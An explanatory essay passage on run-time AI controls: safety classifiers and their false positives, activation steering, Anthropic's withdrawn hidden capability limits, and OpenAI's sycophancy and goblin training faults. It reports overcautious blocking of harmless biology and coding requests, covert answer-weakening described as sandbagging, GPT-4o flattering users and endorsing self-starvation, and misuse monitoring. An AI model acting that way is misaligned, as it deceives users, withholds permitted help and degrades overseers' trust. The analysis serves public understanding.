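When p is very small, the second term in the denominator dominates. This happens even if the classifier is working properly, because harmless requests are so numerous that a tiny fraction of them outnumbers all the harmful ones. If one request in a thousand were harmful instead of one in ten thousand, about half of the same classifier's flags would be correct.

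A developer who adds a safety margin knowingly accepts a higher proportion of false flags. Suppose the developer wants to catch 99.9% of harmful requests instead of 99%, and lowers the classifier's threshold without improving its ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. If the scores follow normal curves, as in the formulas for d′ and c, the rate of false flags rises tenfold.

| Out of a million requests | Original threshold | Wider margin |
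|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked (of 100) | 99 | 99.9 |
| Harmless requests blocked (of 999,900) | about 1,000 | about 10,000 |
| Share of flags that are false | 91% | 99% |

The wider margin catches roughly one more harmful request and blocks 9,000 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed request would cause.

### When one missed request could be a catastrophe

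In the example, the wider margin is worth having if a missed harmful request does more than 10,000 times as much damage as a false flag. A missed request for a biological weapon might do that much damage, though one for an insulting poem would not. Even if only a small fraction of missed weapon requests led to an attack, an attack could kill a great many people, while a false flag usually means an answer from a slightly weaker model. Anthropic makes this argument without calculating a ratio. It knew the classifiers would frustrate legitimate users and accepted this because the misuse of Fable 5 in biology could be catastrophic.

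It also argues that intentions are hard to read in biology. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the germ it protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure collapse. An attacker can therefore present a dangerous project as ordinary research. A classifier or person who judges each request by its apparent purpose will sometimes be wrong, and blocking the whole subject avoids the need to make that judgment.

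The obvious objection to such a blunt control is that a trained model with good sense would allow the requests about giraffes. Anthropic did also train the model to decline dangerous requests, but a determined person with a plausible story may still deceive a model that judges intentions well on average. A separate classifier gives the developer a second chance to catch the request. Anthropic says the alternative to a broad classifier was to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months while it refined the safeguards. During that time, nobody outside the trusted programmes could have used it.

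The argument is weaker where the blocked model gives an attacker no new ability. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it suspended both models for everyone. It then examined the report and found that less capable models, including one from a Chinese company, could identify the same software flaws. Blocking such work inconveniences programmers but barely hinders an attacker, who can use another model.

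Anthropic's earlier classifiers show that a control of this type can have a low error rate when it covers a narrow subject. The company calls them constitutional classifiers because it produces their training examples from a constitution, a written list of rules about what to allow and what to block. Its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version, from 2025, required 23.7% more computing and increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. The January 2026 version refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic and required only around 1% more computing, mainly because a very light check examines every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a check that uses more computing.

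At a false-flag rate of 0.05% per request, a session of 50 requests would have about a 2.5% chance of at least one false flag. Fable 5's classifiers belong to the same family, and their much higher false-flag rates on biology came largely from the decision to cover almost the entire subject. The blocked exam questions were therefore not an unavoidable result of using a classifier.

### Repairs since June

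The first changes came within days and did not require a new model. An Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged to The Register on 10 June that the safeguards were too strict. Understanding AI reported that Fable 5 was soon answering "What is protein?" normally.

When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, the new classifier that Anthropic had trained after Amazon's report flagged more routine coding. *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* describes complaints on Reddit and elsewhere that the filters were stopping many ordinary software tasks. Under pressure from a government that had taken the product off the market, Anthropic had accepted more false alarms so that the classifier would miss fewer harmful requests.

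The August repair improved the classifier itself. Over several weeks, Anthropic's staff rewrote the rules in the biology classifier's constitution to spell out harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They produced new training examples from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still triggered on dangerous material. In Anthropic's tests, this cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. People could now expect Fable 5 to answer questions about laboratory results, symptoms and school biology, but it still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, by then the newer Opus 5.

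If the reduction had applied evenly to the health questions from Boston, the share diverted would have fallen from 49% to about 7%. It probably did not apply evenly, because Anthropic's figure is an average over everything its users ask about biology. Repeating the same 500 questions would show the actual share. The timing also qualifies the claim that run-time controls are quick to repair. Anthropic could change a single answer in days, but it needed about two months from the launch to train the classifier to make a better distinction. Even so, it only had to train a small model with one job, rather than retrain Fable 5.

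On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1, and again sold the same weights with fewer safeguards under the name Mythos 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) presents the adjusted safeguards as one of several responses to customers' concerns. MacRumors (2026) reported that Claude Code users should see around 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Kelly, writing on the blog of the software company Waxell, quotes Anthropic as saying around 60% fewer "interventions per session". Interventions can include correct blocks as well as mistaken ones, so a 60% drop in interventions is not necessarily a 60% drop in false positives.

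Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 suggests that part of the reduction came from letting every user search source code for vulnerabilities, an ambiguous task that Anthropic had earlier chosen to block. Allowing a whole class of requests reduces interventions even if the classifier is no better at telling an attacker from a programmer. Anthropic also widened the safety margin around the tasks it still blocks, because the new model was better at cyberattacks. It reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but says the safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

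The system card counts a block as a false positive only if the classifier was not intended to block that use. A chemist whose honest question about drug design goes to Opus would call that a false positive, but it does not count as one because Anthropic intends to block drug design. Anthropic's false-positive figures can therefore improve a great deal while professional researchers notice little change. The company still advises against using Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology and drug development, but it offers vetted scientists more permissive access through a separate verification programme.

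Anthropic's billing rules give a rough indication of where the errors are now. To discourage people from probing the safeguards at scale, the company charges developers for some requests that it refuses before writing anything, but only in categories where it had found few false positives as of September 2026. These include biology but not cybersecurity. Users who ask for routine security work can still expect Fable 5 and 5.1 to switch models often. By November, Anthropic's smaller models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, also had classifiers that can decline requests, though the company sets them for each model according to what that model can do.

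Anthropic has also added a check that does not interrupt the user. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. After each answer, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the request may have been harmful, gives the conversation a priority for human review and explains its judgment in a sentence. The check takes little extra compute because the model already has the whole conversation in memory. A higher error rate is tolerable here because a mistaken flag adds to a reviewer's queue but the user still gets an answer.

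On Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Anthropic has used it since June. Zhang and colleagues report that it uncovered large-scale misuse other methods had missed and helped improve the other classifiers. But the 78% measures agreement with another AI system, so any mistake the two systems share would count as a success.

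## Steering a model's internal activations: Golden Gate Claude and Claude Fable 5's hidden limits

The classifiers that reacted to "hello" check text and decide which model will answer it. Activation steering instead changes the model's internal state. Anthropic demonstrated the technique in May 2024 with Golden Gate Claude, a chatbot that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. In June 2026, the company listed steering among the methods it might use to weaken some of Claude Fable 5's answers without telling the user.

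### Finding a direction and adding it

A language model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer, its state at each token is a long list of numbers, written h. A common hypothesis is that a concept such as joy corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, so that moving h in that direction makes the model's text more joyful.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, found such directions by comparing texts. For each concept, a language model wrote 500 passages under a system prompt that asked for the concept. The model they wanted to steer then wrote 500 more from an empty prompt. (In some experiments the second set expressed the opposite concept instead.) They recorded h at one layer for every passage, averaged each set and subtracted:

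v = (average h for the joyful passages) − (average h for the other passages)

What the two sets share, such as ordinary grammar, largely cancels out, but accidental differences remain in v. If the joyful passages happen to be chattier, for example, v will make the model chattier too.

When the model runs, the developer changes its state at the chosen layer:

h becomes h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push toward the concept. At zero the model is unchanged, and a negative value pushes it away.

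Nothing in αv depends on what the user asked. The effect is easiest to see in a simplified model, where the steered state goes straight to the last step and a matrix W turns it into a score for each possible next word:

W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv

Only the first term, Wh, depends on the question. As an invented example, suppose someone asks how to spend $10 and the model can answer lunch, a book or a bridge toll, with scores of 3, 2 and −2. Each unit of α adds 3 to the toll's score and nothing to the others. To convert the scores to probabilities, the model raises e to each score and divides each result by the sum of the results.

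| α | Lunch | Book | Bridge toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.7% | 26.8% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 24.5% | 9.0% | 66.5% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 0.7% | 97.6% |

Each unit of α multiplies the odds of the toll by about 20. It would do the same whether the question was about sights in San Francisco, where the bridge is a good answer, or about insulin, where it is absurd. In a real model, later layers process the changed state, so the same push has somewhat different effects on different texts.

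### Too weak and too strong

If α is too small, the target concept remains rare, as in the second row of the table. As α grows, the probability of most words first rises and then falls, because a few words closely tied to the concept crowd out the rest. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved this for a simplified model. They also showed that unrelated words peak before words related to the concept, which leaves a useful range of α where the concept is prominent and the model's vocabulary is still varied. The peaks depend on the prompt, so a value of α that suits one prompt can be wrong for another.

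According to the same analysis, steering also increases the model's average error in predicting text, in proportion to α² when α is small. A perfectly trained model already predicts as well as it can, so a tiny push in either direction barely increases the error, but doubling a small push roughly quadruples the increase. This rule holds only for α near zero and for the average over all text, so steering could still improve a particular skill.

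When α is very large, the output no longer depends on the prompt. This is because the model rescales its state to a standard size before calculating its final scores. If αv is a thousand times larger than the rest of the state, almost nothing but v remains after rescaling. At α = 200, the most likely next words for a model steered towards joy included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". Steering towards mathematics produced "algebra" and "Pythagorean". Experiments on eleven models broadly matched the theory, although at some strengths the most likely next token was a punctuation mark and the text broke down.

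### Golden Gate Claude

Anthropic found the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in another way, by training a separate network to break down the activations of its model Claude 3 Sonnet into millions of recurring patterns, which its researchers called features. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes a feature that became active when the input mentioned or showed the bridge. The researchers turned this feature up and let the public talk to the modified model. UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024) explains that they "clamped" the feature, holding it at a chosen value whatever the text.

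When asked how to spend $10, Golden Gate Claude recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It wrote a love story about a car that couldn't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. When users asked what it imagined it looked like, it was likely to describe the bridge. In *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison asked it to name a pet pelican, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", to suit the bird's "striking orange color and beautiful suspension cables".

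These answers are out of context but coherent. The love story has a lover and a beloved, and paying the toll is a real way to spend money. This is likely because the feature is normally high only when the bridge is already being discussed. With the feature held high, the later layers continued every conversation as if the bridge had already come up, and fitted it into whatever the user had requested.

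Grok's remarks about South Africa came from a text instruction, which a model with better judgment might have recognised as irrelevant to baseball. A clamped feature has no wording to interpret or condition to check. Golden Gate Claude received the full question each time, but the clamp pushed it towards the bridge regardless of what the question was.

Anthropic offered Golden Gate Claude for 24 hours as a research demonstration, behind a separate button, and warned that it might behave in unexpected or even jarring ways, so its behavior was not a product failure. The company called the method a "precise, surgical change" to the model's activations, and contrasted it with a system prompt and with further training. The change was precise in that the researchers knew which feature they had altered and could restore it at once, but it affected replies on nearly every subject. Anthropic also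 suggested using the technique on features related to safety, such as dangerous computer code or deception. Keeping one of these features strongly active in every conversation would probably cause the same problem, such as malware warnings in a reply about cooking.

### What steering costs

A developer can steer a finished model away from a bad habit or try to prevent the habit in training. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) compares the two approaches on small models from Alibaba and Meta. The researchers extracted directions for traits such as malice, flattery and making up facts, then trained the models on flawed data, including wrong answers to math problems. This training unexpectedly produced all three traits.

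Subtracting the direction while the trained model ran reduced the bad trait, but the model also did worse on MMLU, a set of exam questions. As an alternative, the researchers added the malicious direction during training and removed it afterwards. Training changes the weights only as much as needed to reproduce the examples. If the added direction already produces the malice in the examples, training changes the weights less, and removing the direction afterwards removes most of the malice. This kept the traits down with little or no loss on MMLU. However, a single exam is a narrow measure of ability, and the method requires knowing before training which trait to guard against.

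Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, measured the side effects of steering more broadly. They tested 23 methods on two of Google's small Gemma 2 models, with up to 500 target concepts and 15 measures that included mathematics, bias and resistance to misuse. The side effects generally grew as the steering got stronger. Any steering method that expressed the target concept more strongly than a written instruction did also caused more damage overall.

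The table shows results for three methods on the smaller model. An AI judge scored the answers from 0 to 2 for how clearly they expressed the concept, their relevance to the request and their fluency. Each figure is the change from the unsteered model's score, first for English prompts and then averaged across Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts.

| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
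|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, as in the formula for v | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |
| RePS, which learns its changes from preferred answers | 0.92 / 0.89 | 0.48 / 0.82 | 0.17 / 0.43 |
| A-PSR, with learned directions and a strength that varies by token | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |

With the simplest method, steering made the answers express the concept more but reduced their relevance by almost as much. When the language changed, steering remained just as effective but did more than twice as much damage. A developer who had checked only that steering still worked in Korean would have missed the added damage.

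The test itself causes some loss of relevance, because a model scores higher by working a concept into answers to general requests, much as Golden Gate Claude did. But that can't explain the loss of fluency, or why relevance fell further in other languages. Both models were small and two years old, so the exact losses may not apply to a current product.

Other research helps to explain why the side effects of steering are hard to foresee. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three openly available models. Often, steering towards one behaviour strengthened a second, while steering towards the second weakened the first. The similarity between two behaviours' steering directions explained at most 23% of these effects. A developer therefore can't establish that a direction is safe by checking that it points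 away from the directions for harmful behaviours.

A direction may also stop working properly when the model plays a different character. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* finds that the pattern for a trait such as assertiveness changes with the persona set by the prompt. Developers usually extract directions from the model's standard assistant persona, so their steering may be least reliable when a user has persuaded the model to drop that persona.

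### Improvements since 2025

A-PSR varies the strength of its push with the model's state at each token, which partly corrects the fault in Golden Gate Claude, whose push was the same everywhere. It also damaged fluency much less than the simple method did, while expressing the concept far more. On the larger Gemma model, it raised the concept score by 1.30 out of 2 and worsened eleven other measures by an average of 0.12, with each measure adjusted for its range. Yang and colleagues found that methods with learned directions generally did better than those that only compare averages.

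Developers can also get some warning of side effects before they steer a model. The forecasting study presents a method that ranks the likely effects and predicts whether each behaviour will become stronger or weaker. In Yang and colleagues' tests, weak steering sometimes even improved scores unrelated to the target, and reversing its direction removed or reversed the gain.

Another approach is to use steering only as a training aid. In *VSPO*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted to teach models habits they rarely showed, such as explaining at an expert level or resisting misleading context. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with this because it can't reward an answer the model never gives. They therefore had the model answer the same question while steered at different strengths, for example −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. Each answer earned a reward for being correct plus a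 bonus proportional to the steering strength. Training then adjusted the unsteered model towards the answers with the highest totals.

The finished model shows the habit without steering. On two sets of mathematics and general knowledge questions, the method controlled the habits better than several alternatives and maintained or improved accuracy. But because the habit is now trained into the model, the developer can no longer switch it off by setting α to zero.

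Steering is also still useful in laboratories, where odd side effects don't reach customers. The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes tests in which Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs that it knew it was being evaluated, to see whether its behaviour changed.

### The hidden limits in Fable 5

The first version of the same system card, dated 9 June 2026, announced that steering would be used on customers. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the passage. Fable 5 would be less effective on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that prepare training data, linking many computers for training, or designing chips for machine learning. It would still answer these requests itself instead of switching to another model. Unlike the classifiers for biology and cybersecurity, "these safeguards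 will not be visible to the user."

According to the card, Anthropic could modify the prompt, apply steering vectors, or use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. A developer can apply the extra weights to some requests and not others, so this method uses training to produce a run-time control. The card introduced the list with "methods such as", so it may be incomplete. Anthropic has not said which method it used on any request, so steering may have played a large part in the episode or none.

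Unlike Golden Gate Claude's constant steering, these limits applied only when triggered, so a question about giraffes would not ordinarily have been affected. But a trigger can misfire, as Fable 5's other classifiers did on "hello", and the user would then have received a somewhat worse answer without being told. People discovered the mistaken biology blocks within a day because the product had visibly changed models, but nobody could have compiled a similar list of mistakes for the hidden limits.

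Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of requests, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The rate for those organisations could have been much higher. If they sent 1% of all requests, for example, about 3% of their requests would have been affected. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, many people on Twitter insisted that the true figure must be higher. Outsiders had no way to show that it was, or to confirm Anthropic's number.

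Weakening one ability without harming others was evidently difficult. The revised card reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, along with what Anthropic calls apparent distress. Anthropic then monitored the model's behaviour and internal activity for signs of distress and found no increase with the version it launched. The reasoning failures resemble the side effects in the steering studies, but the card doesn't identify the method that caused them.

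### The objections and the reversal

Criticism began within hours of the launch. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that many critics thought a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user that it won't. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the covert loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that companies exaggerate AI dangers to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, formerly of Anthropic, feared for AI research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. The card's examples were much narrower, but a scientist who got a poor answer could not have ruled out the limits as the cause.

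Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more concentrated. In a post that Fortune (2026) quotes, he proposed instead that the laboratory with the leading model should agree not to use it for frontier AI, and that everyone else should have access to it.

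Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up AI developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, but the developers it worried about most were also the most likely to ignore those terms, which is a reason to add a technical limit but not to hide it.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the company explained the secrecy. If a safeguard displays a notice, users can find its boundary by rewording their request until the notice disappears, so the developer needs a wide safety margin. A hidden limit gives users no such signal, so it can be narrow, and Anthropic could launch quickly with very few false positives.

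The reasoning is sound but incomplete. A rival laboratory could still detect a hidden limit by checking whether Fable 5's training code ran slowly or whether its advice worked, but each test would take far longer than looking for a notice. thezvi accepted this logic but still thought the policy was a serious mistake, because it ignored the harm caused by suspicion. If 3% of requests came from people worried about sabotage, that would do more harm than openly sending 0.3% of requests to a weaker model.

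Suppose 2% of the answers a programmer gets are poor for ordinary reasons and another 0.03% are poor because of a hidden limit. Only about one poor answer in 70 is then deliberate, but the programmer can't tell which one and may doubt them all. With a visible fallback, the programmer knows which answers to discount.

On 10 June Anthropic told reporters that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Users would now see when a flagged request was sent to Opus 4.8. The company warned that visible limits would be easier to work around, so there would be more false positives while it improved the classifiers. The change addressed the complaint about secrecy but not Howard's. Willison wrote that it would be much better to drop this category of refusals.

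Anthropic replaced the passage in its card on 11 June. The card's list of changes notes that an earlier version described different safeguards, but the original wording survives mainly because Willison and others had copied it. The reversal came about two days after launch, one of the fastest repairs of any control in a major AI product. It was quick because Anthropic had disclosed the policy. If the 319-page card had omitted it, critics would have had nothing to object to and might never have traced a weak answer to its cause.

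### Forethought's argument about training aims

The episode also affects how far the public can rely on documents such as Claude's constitution. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, notes that the constitution tells Claude to help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response". Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. Anthropic trained the model towards this standard and then built a product that gave secretly weakened answers. The essay concludes that a published training aim cannot by itself guarantee how an AI product will behave.

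One could reply that the limits didn't contradict the constitution, because the constitution governs Claude and Anthropic imposed the limits. How well this reply works depends on the method. If steering made the model worse at designing training systems, the model might have given the best answer it still could, without concealing anything. But an added prompt telling it to hold back would have asked it to do exactly what the constitution forbids. Forethought itself calls the conflict only plausible. In either case, though, the answer was weaker than it appeared, so the distinction would have made no difference to someone who relied on the constitution to decide whether to trust that answer.

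Forethought's conclusion therefore holds even if Claude never broke its own rules, because it requires only one product whose behaviour departed from the published aim while the aim stayed the same. As thezvi noticed, there was a related tension in Anthropic's card. Anthropic assessed the risk that a fault in the model's values might lead it to undermine research at other AI developers, but the hidden limits would have deliberately made Fable 5 less useful to some of those developers.

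The essay also warns that a company could put such methods to worse use, making an honest model less honest on sensitive questions, or an impartial one favour a government, whenever a classifier detected the chosen subject. The company could target a political party or a single person, and governments could press it to do so. Forethought offers no evidence that any company has done this. The Fable 5 episode makes the warning more believable, because Anthropic had built a classifier to select requests and a way to alter the answers without telling users, which is most of what these uses would require.

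Forethought also argues that such changes would be far easier to hide than changes to a training aim. This is convincing about speed and targeting, since an engineer can apply a run-time change to one customer for an afternoon without changing the weights. It is less convincing about secrecy in general, because training can also produce hidden slants, as in DeepSeek's R1. thezvi notes that every AI company suppresses some answers in ways users can't see. Outsiders could study R1's slant only because DeepSeek had released the weights. With a closed model, they can't inspect the weights or the controls around them.

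Forethought proposes that companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that alter answers only under certain conditions, so that an employee who found one would have good reason to report it. The pledge also requires disclosure to be prominent, because a ban on undisclosed interventions would have allowed the Fable 5 limits, which Anthropic did disclose. Companies could go further and publish a "system spec" that covers the whole product, including its prompts, classifiers and steering.

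Such a document would have to distinguish harmful interference from ordinary safety work. Describing every trigger would, for example, help spammers avoid Anthropic's spam checks. A company could instead state what its controls may never do, such as weaken an answer while presenting it as complete. Forethought considers voluntary pledges rather weak protection and wants third parties to verify them eventually. Verifiers would need access to the running system, because comparing answers from several test accounts would not reveal a limit applied to only one customer.

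## Flattery and goblins: two trained failures at OpenAI

Anthropic deliberately built hidden limits into Fable 5 and withdrew them about two days after launch. Two faults in OpenAI's models, by contrast, were unintended results of training. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter its users. From late 2025 OpenAI's models mentioned goblins more and more often, including in unrelated conversations. In each case OpenAI used a system prompt to limit the fault before it could replace or retrain the model.

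### A reward for pleasing users

In April 2025, ChatGPT ran on the model GPT-4o and had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI released an update to the model over 24 and 25 April. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations to celebrate hunger pangs and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

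OpenAI trains such an update with a combination of weighted reward signals, which measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. For this update OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

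Changing the weights can reverse what training teaches. Suppose, for example, that a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan and the model writes two answers.

| Answer | Primary score | Thumbs score | Total if thumbs count for 20% | Total if thumbs count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

At a weight of 20%, training makes the candid answer more likely. At 40%, it makes the flattering answer more likely, although the scores haven't changed. The switch happens when the weight passes one third, and the developer gets no warning.

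The thumbs signal may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but its early assessment was that they did harm in combination. It did not publish a test that removed one change at a time, so we can only guess how much each contributed.

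### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, as did its A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. One measure in such tests is the share of thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses, the same sort of feedback that the new reward used. A model trained to win users' approval could be expected to do well on this measure, so the measure was not an independent check.

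None of the tests a model had to pass before release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, but sycophancy put ordinary users at risk if they had a bad idea or were going through a difficult time. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released the model anyway because the users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

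The flattery was also harder to notice than a nonsensical reply, such as a comment about South Africa in response to a question about baseball. A flattering reply is fluent and on topic, and the user who receives it may like it and so not report it. One reply is often not enough to reveal the fault, because a good essay deserves praise. A tester would have to submit a bad essay as well, or present the same dispute from both sides, and compare the replies.

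Flattery can still be an out-of-context failure. Encouragement suits someone who has started running, but the April model gave it to someone who described dizziness from not eating. A person who read only that message would have known not to encourage them. The model's response is less absurd than Grok's baseball reply but more dangerous, because a user is more likely to act on encouragement than on an obvious malfunction.

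### The prompt edit and the rollback

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen enough complaints and internal signals to act. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt, which it said was meant to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly". On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. The restoration took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

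OpenAI did not publish the wording of the edit or any measurement of its effect. It went back to the old model soon afterwards, which suggests that the company did not think a prompt was enough.

A rollback fixes a fault caused by training without any more training. OpenAI still had the earlier weights and could run them again, so it hardly mattered that changing a model's weights is supposedly slow. OpenAI did lose whatever else the update had improved. A rollback also depends on noticing the fault soon and having an earlier version without it.

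OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised changes to both training and system prompts. Willison (2025) found this account "relatively thin", but compared the longer one published on 2 May to a good engineering report on an outage. In that second account, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the numbers looked good. TechRadar's *ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless* reports that some users still consider the flattery as bad as ever, though the reporter's own five tests did not support them.

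### Where the goblins came from

The second fault grew over several generations of models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign to November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for the check to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

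A 175% rise means 2.75 times as many mentions, but OpenAI did not publish the rate itself. The company wasn't especially alarmed at the time. A "little goblin" in one answer can be charming, and programmers have long called mysterious faults gremlins. As with flattery, most individual replies were defensible, and the problem was how often such replies occurred.

With GPT-5.4, in early 2026, OpenAI and its users noticed a larger increase, and this time the company found a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and each choice added a system prompt. The one called Nerdy described the model as "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and told it to undercut pretension through playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Per response, that is about 78 times as many mentions as in the rest of ChatGPT:

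(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

A prompt alone could produce such a concentration. The parts of the Nerdy prompt that OpenAI published don't mention creatures, but a model told to be playful might well use one in a metaphor. The prompt would not explain why the numbers grew from one model to the next, so OpenAI examined the training.

OpenAI used Codex, its AI tool for programmers, to compare answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, it compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers containing neither. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.

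If mentioning creatures had no effect on the reward, one would expect a figure near half. The 76.2% is a share of datasets, though, and OpenAI did not publish the size of the advantage in each. The comparison also does not prove that the reward responded to the words themselves, because the reward was supposed to favour playful answers, and those may contain more goblins. Either way, training would have made goblins more common.

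### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the goblins appeared elsewhere. To find out why, the company tracked mentions during training both with the prompt and without it. They rose by nearly the same proportion in each. If mentions doubled from 10% to 20% of Nerdy answers, for instance, they would also have roughly doubled in other answers, perhaps from 0.1% to 0.2%. (These percentages are invented.)

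OpenAI describes a loop with five steps:

1. Training under the Nerdy prompt rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a creature metaphor.
3. The model uses such metaphors more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. OpenAI reuses some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce good answers.
5. The model becomes still more likely to write about creatures, and so do the answers that later training may draw on.

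The habit can spread beyond the Nerdy prompt at two points in this loop. First, the model uses the same weights with or without that prompt, so training with the prompt can also change other answers. Second, if developers reuse a Nerdy answer as a training example without the prompt, the model learns to treat the goblin as part of a good ordinary answer. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for its next model, GPT-5.5, along with mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It did not publish an experiment showing how much each route contributed.

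Even a mild preference can have a large effect if the loop repeats. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers contain a creature, and that the developer keeps 75% of those answers as training examples but only 50% of the rest. Creatures then appear in about 1.5% of the examples. If the next model reproduces that share and the developer selects answers the same way each time, the share reaches about 7% after five rounds. These numbers are also invented, but they show how the word "goblin" can spread without anyone wanting it to or even noticing.

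### A test on small models

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied when a habit learned under one system prompt appears under others, with the goblins as one of its cases. The researchers trained two small, openly available models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on example answers rather than with rewards. They made the examples by telling a language model to include a goblin in every answer to ordinary requests. When asked for the time in Perth, it invoked "the ancient wisdom of the goblins".

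They then trained separate copies of each model, each with a different system prompt before every example, and counted goblins under that prompt and under others:

narrowness = (goblin rate under the training prompt) − (average goblin rate under other prompts)

A high narrowness means the habit stayed under the prompt used in training. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", the Qwen model mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others, a narrowness of 16.6 points. Training under the first line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt gave a narrowness of 61.9 points, so the habit hardly spread to other prompts.

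Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to a default character that all of a model's other roles share. They measured how far each system prompt moved the model's internal state from its state with no system prompt. The further a prompt moved it, the more the habits learned under that prompt tended to stay confined to it. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama, averaged over the goblin habit and three others. A bland prompt leaves the model close to its default character, so training under that prompt changes the character for every other prompt as well.

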